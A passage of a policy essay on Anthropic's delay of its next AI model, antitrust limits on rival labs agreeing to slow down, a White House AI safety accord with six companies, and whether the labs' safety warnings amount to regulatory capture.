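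The delay sets Anthropic back in a race where, as Amodei put it, the American leaders are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. But Anthropic is also short of computing capacity, so the delay probably hurts it less, and its existing models stayed on sale throughout.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November, about one every two and a half months. If it finishes training new models about that often, a 14-day wait would cover less than a fifth of the time between them, while 60 to 90 days would cover most or all of it. Parekh notes that Amodei calls all of these voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

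Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, adding roughly $130 billion to its value. Investors may have believed that safer models would sell better, or that Amodei's proposals would lead to rules that suited Anthropic. Unconfirmed rumours also claimed that the company had found a way to break widely used encryption, and some investors may have taken the delay as a sign of an unusually powerful model. The rise is therefore weak evidence of why Anthropic slowed down, though it suggests that a company that is ahead can delay briefly without serious financial harm.

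Anthropic took these steps after months of growing criticism from people worried about AI safety. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had already broken with the company, some arguing that it has pushed the whole industry towards AI that improves itself. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

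### Why the companies can't simply agree to slow down

Competition law lets a company slow down alone but makes it risky to agree on a slowdown with rivals. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. Executives who make such agreements can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

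A good motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. An association of engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not decide otherwise. AI companies that agreed to delay their models for the public's safety would be making a similar argument.

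Enforcers have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors, because companies have been accused of using them to make products less safe for the public. In 1969 the US government accused the main American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Union fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. If companies were generally allowed to agree on how fast to improve technology, these carmakers would have been protected too.

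The law still allows companies to share safety research and warn each other about attacks. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Rivals can also lobby together for regulation, since the Supreme Court has held that joint lobbying is generally exempt from antitrust law.

The government has several ways to permit more coordination between the companies. The Justice Department can tell them in writing that it does not currently intend to challenge their plan, although customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also protects companies that carry out a voluntary agreement under government supervision. Congress could pass a specific exemption or require every company to slow down, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

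Competition law is therefore a good explanation for why the companies haven't slowed down together, but not for shortened tests or late safety reports, because each company can fix those alone.

### What the White House accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, two and a half weeks after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "police yourselves" while pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

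The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and the Chinese developers did not sign. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to a 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls.

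These commitments bring Google, Meta and SpaceX closer to the first of Amodei's steps, and it should be easy to check in January whether each company has an auditor. The auditors could be much less useful than embedded evaluators if they see only what the company shows them. The deadlines don't require any company to slow down or hold back a model.

The accord would also do little about misuse by the government that sponsored it. Days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An intelligence chief is well placed to watch for foreign spies and terrorists but is unlikely to object if an American agency wants AI for surveillance.

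Amodei now wants Congress to go further. His November essay proposes five rules for companies at or near the frontier: risk assessments whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next, and a ban on training or releasing models whose protections are too weak for their capabilities. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing and could block a release or even internal training. Democrats take control of Congress in January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects them to be more willing to regulate AI, though the White House may resist.

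### Do the warnings protect the companies that give them?

Critics have long suspected that the leading labs talk about danger to obtain rules that keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or trying to turn regulation to its own advantage. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar charge against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in 2023, saying their warnings would help people who wanted to ban open research on AI. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay on AI risk reads partly as "a positioning statement".

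The economic logic is sound. Suppose a rule costs every developer $50 million a year in tests, audits and paperwork. That would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third quarter's pace, but half the revenue of a startup with sales of $100 million. Open-weight developers couldn't obey a rule that required them to monitor their users or switch off a dangerous model, however much they spent, because they don't control the copies people download.

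The companies' best answer is to exempt small developers. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing companies that are not at the frontier, and his November proposals would do this. But the exemption would not help the open-weight developers that most threaten the labs' prices, because Moonshot and Alibaba are large and their models are only some months behind. If American rules kept Moonshot's Kimi out of the country, companies like DoorDash would probably move some of the work they do with it to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would slow the same competitors.

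A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists insincere, but they were a good reason for lawmakers not to let the bootleggers write the details of the bans.

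The companies' lobbying is some evidence against the charge that they planned to capture the regulator. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety plans and outside audits for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have spared nearly all startups, so companies that wanted to burden small rivals had little reason to like it. It was also the main chance that year to get the regulation some of the companies had called for. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Musk supported it, and Anthropic asked for it to be weakened before deciding that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta evidently feared rules for themselves more than they hoped to gain from them, which makes a plan to capture the regulator unlikely. Their opposition also makes it harder to believe that they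 gave misuse a high priority.

The charge fits Anthropic better, since it has consistently asked for more regulation. In January, Amodei (2026) called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. By September, when Anthropic was arguably in the lead, he was calling for a slowdown. A cynic would say he wanted to stop the race while his company was winning. Amodei would answer that over the summer AI's role in its own development had changed and Hugging Face had been attacked. The two explanations fit the timing equally well.

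The details of his proposals are more informative. The waiting period he proposes applies when a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would bind the leader first and let the others catch up. If Anthropic only wanted to protect its lead, it would prefer a rule that slowed every company by the same proportion. His export proposals, by contrast, favor Anthropic, since they restrain its rivals and do it very little harm.

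Some better tests of the companies' sincerity are coming soon. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Extending it after a rival has released a better model would be much stronger evidence than starting it while ahead. METR's reports should help, especially if they include findings that embarrass the company. If another lab overtakes Anthropic and Amodei still supports a speed limit, the cynical explanation will be hard to defend. For OpenAI, Google and xAI, a good test would be whether they give evaluators the same access before a law requires it.
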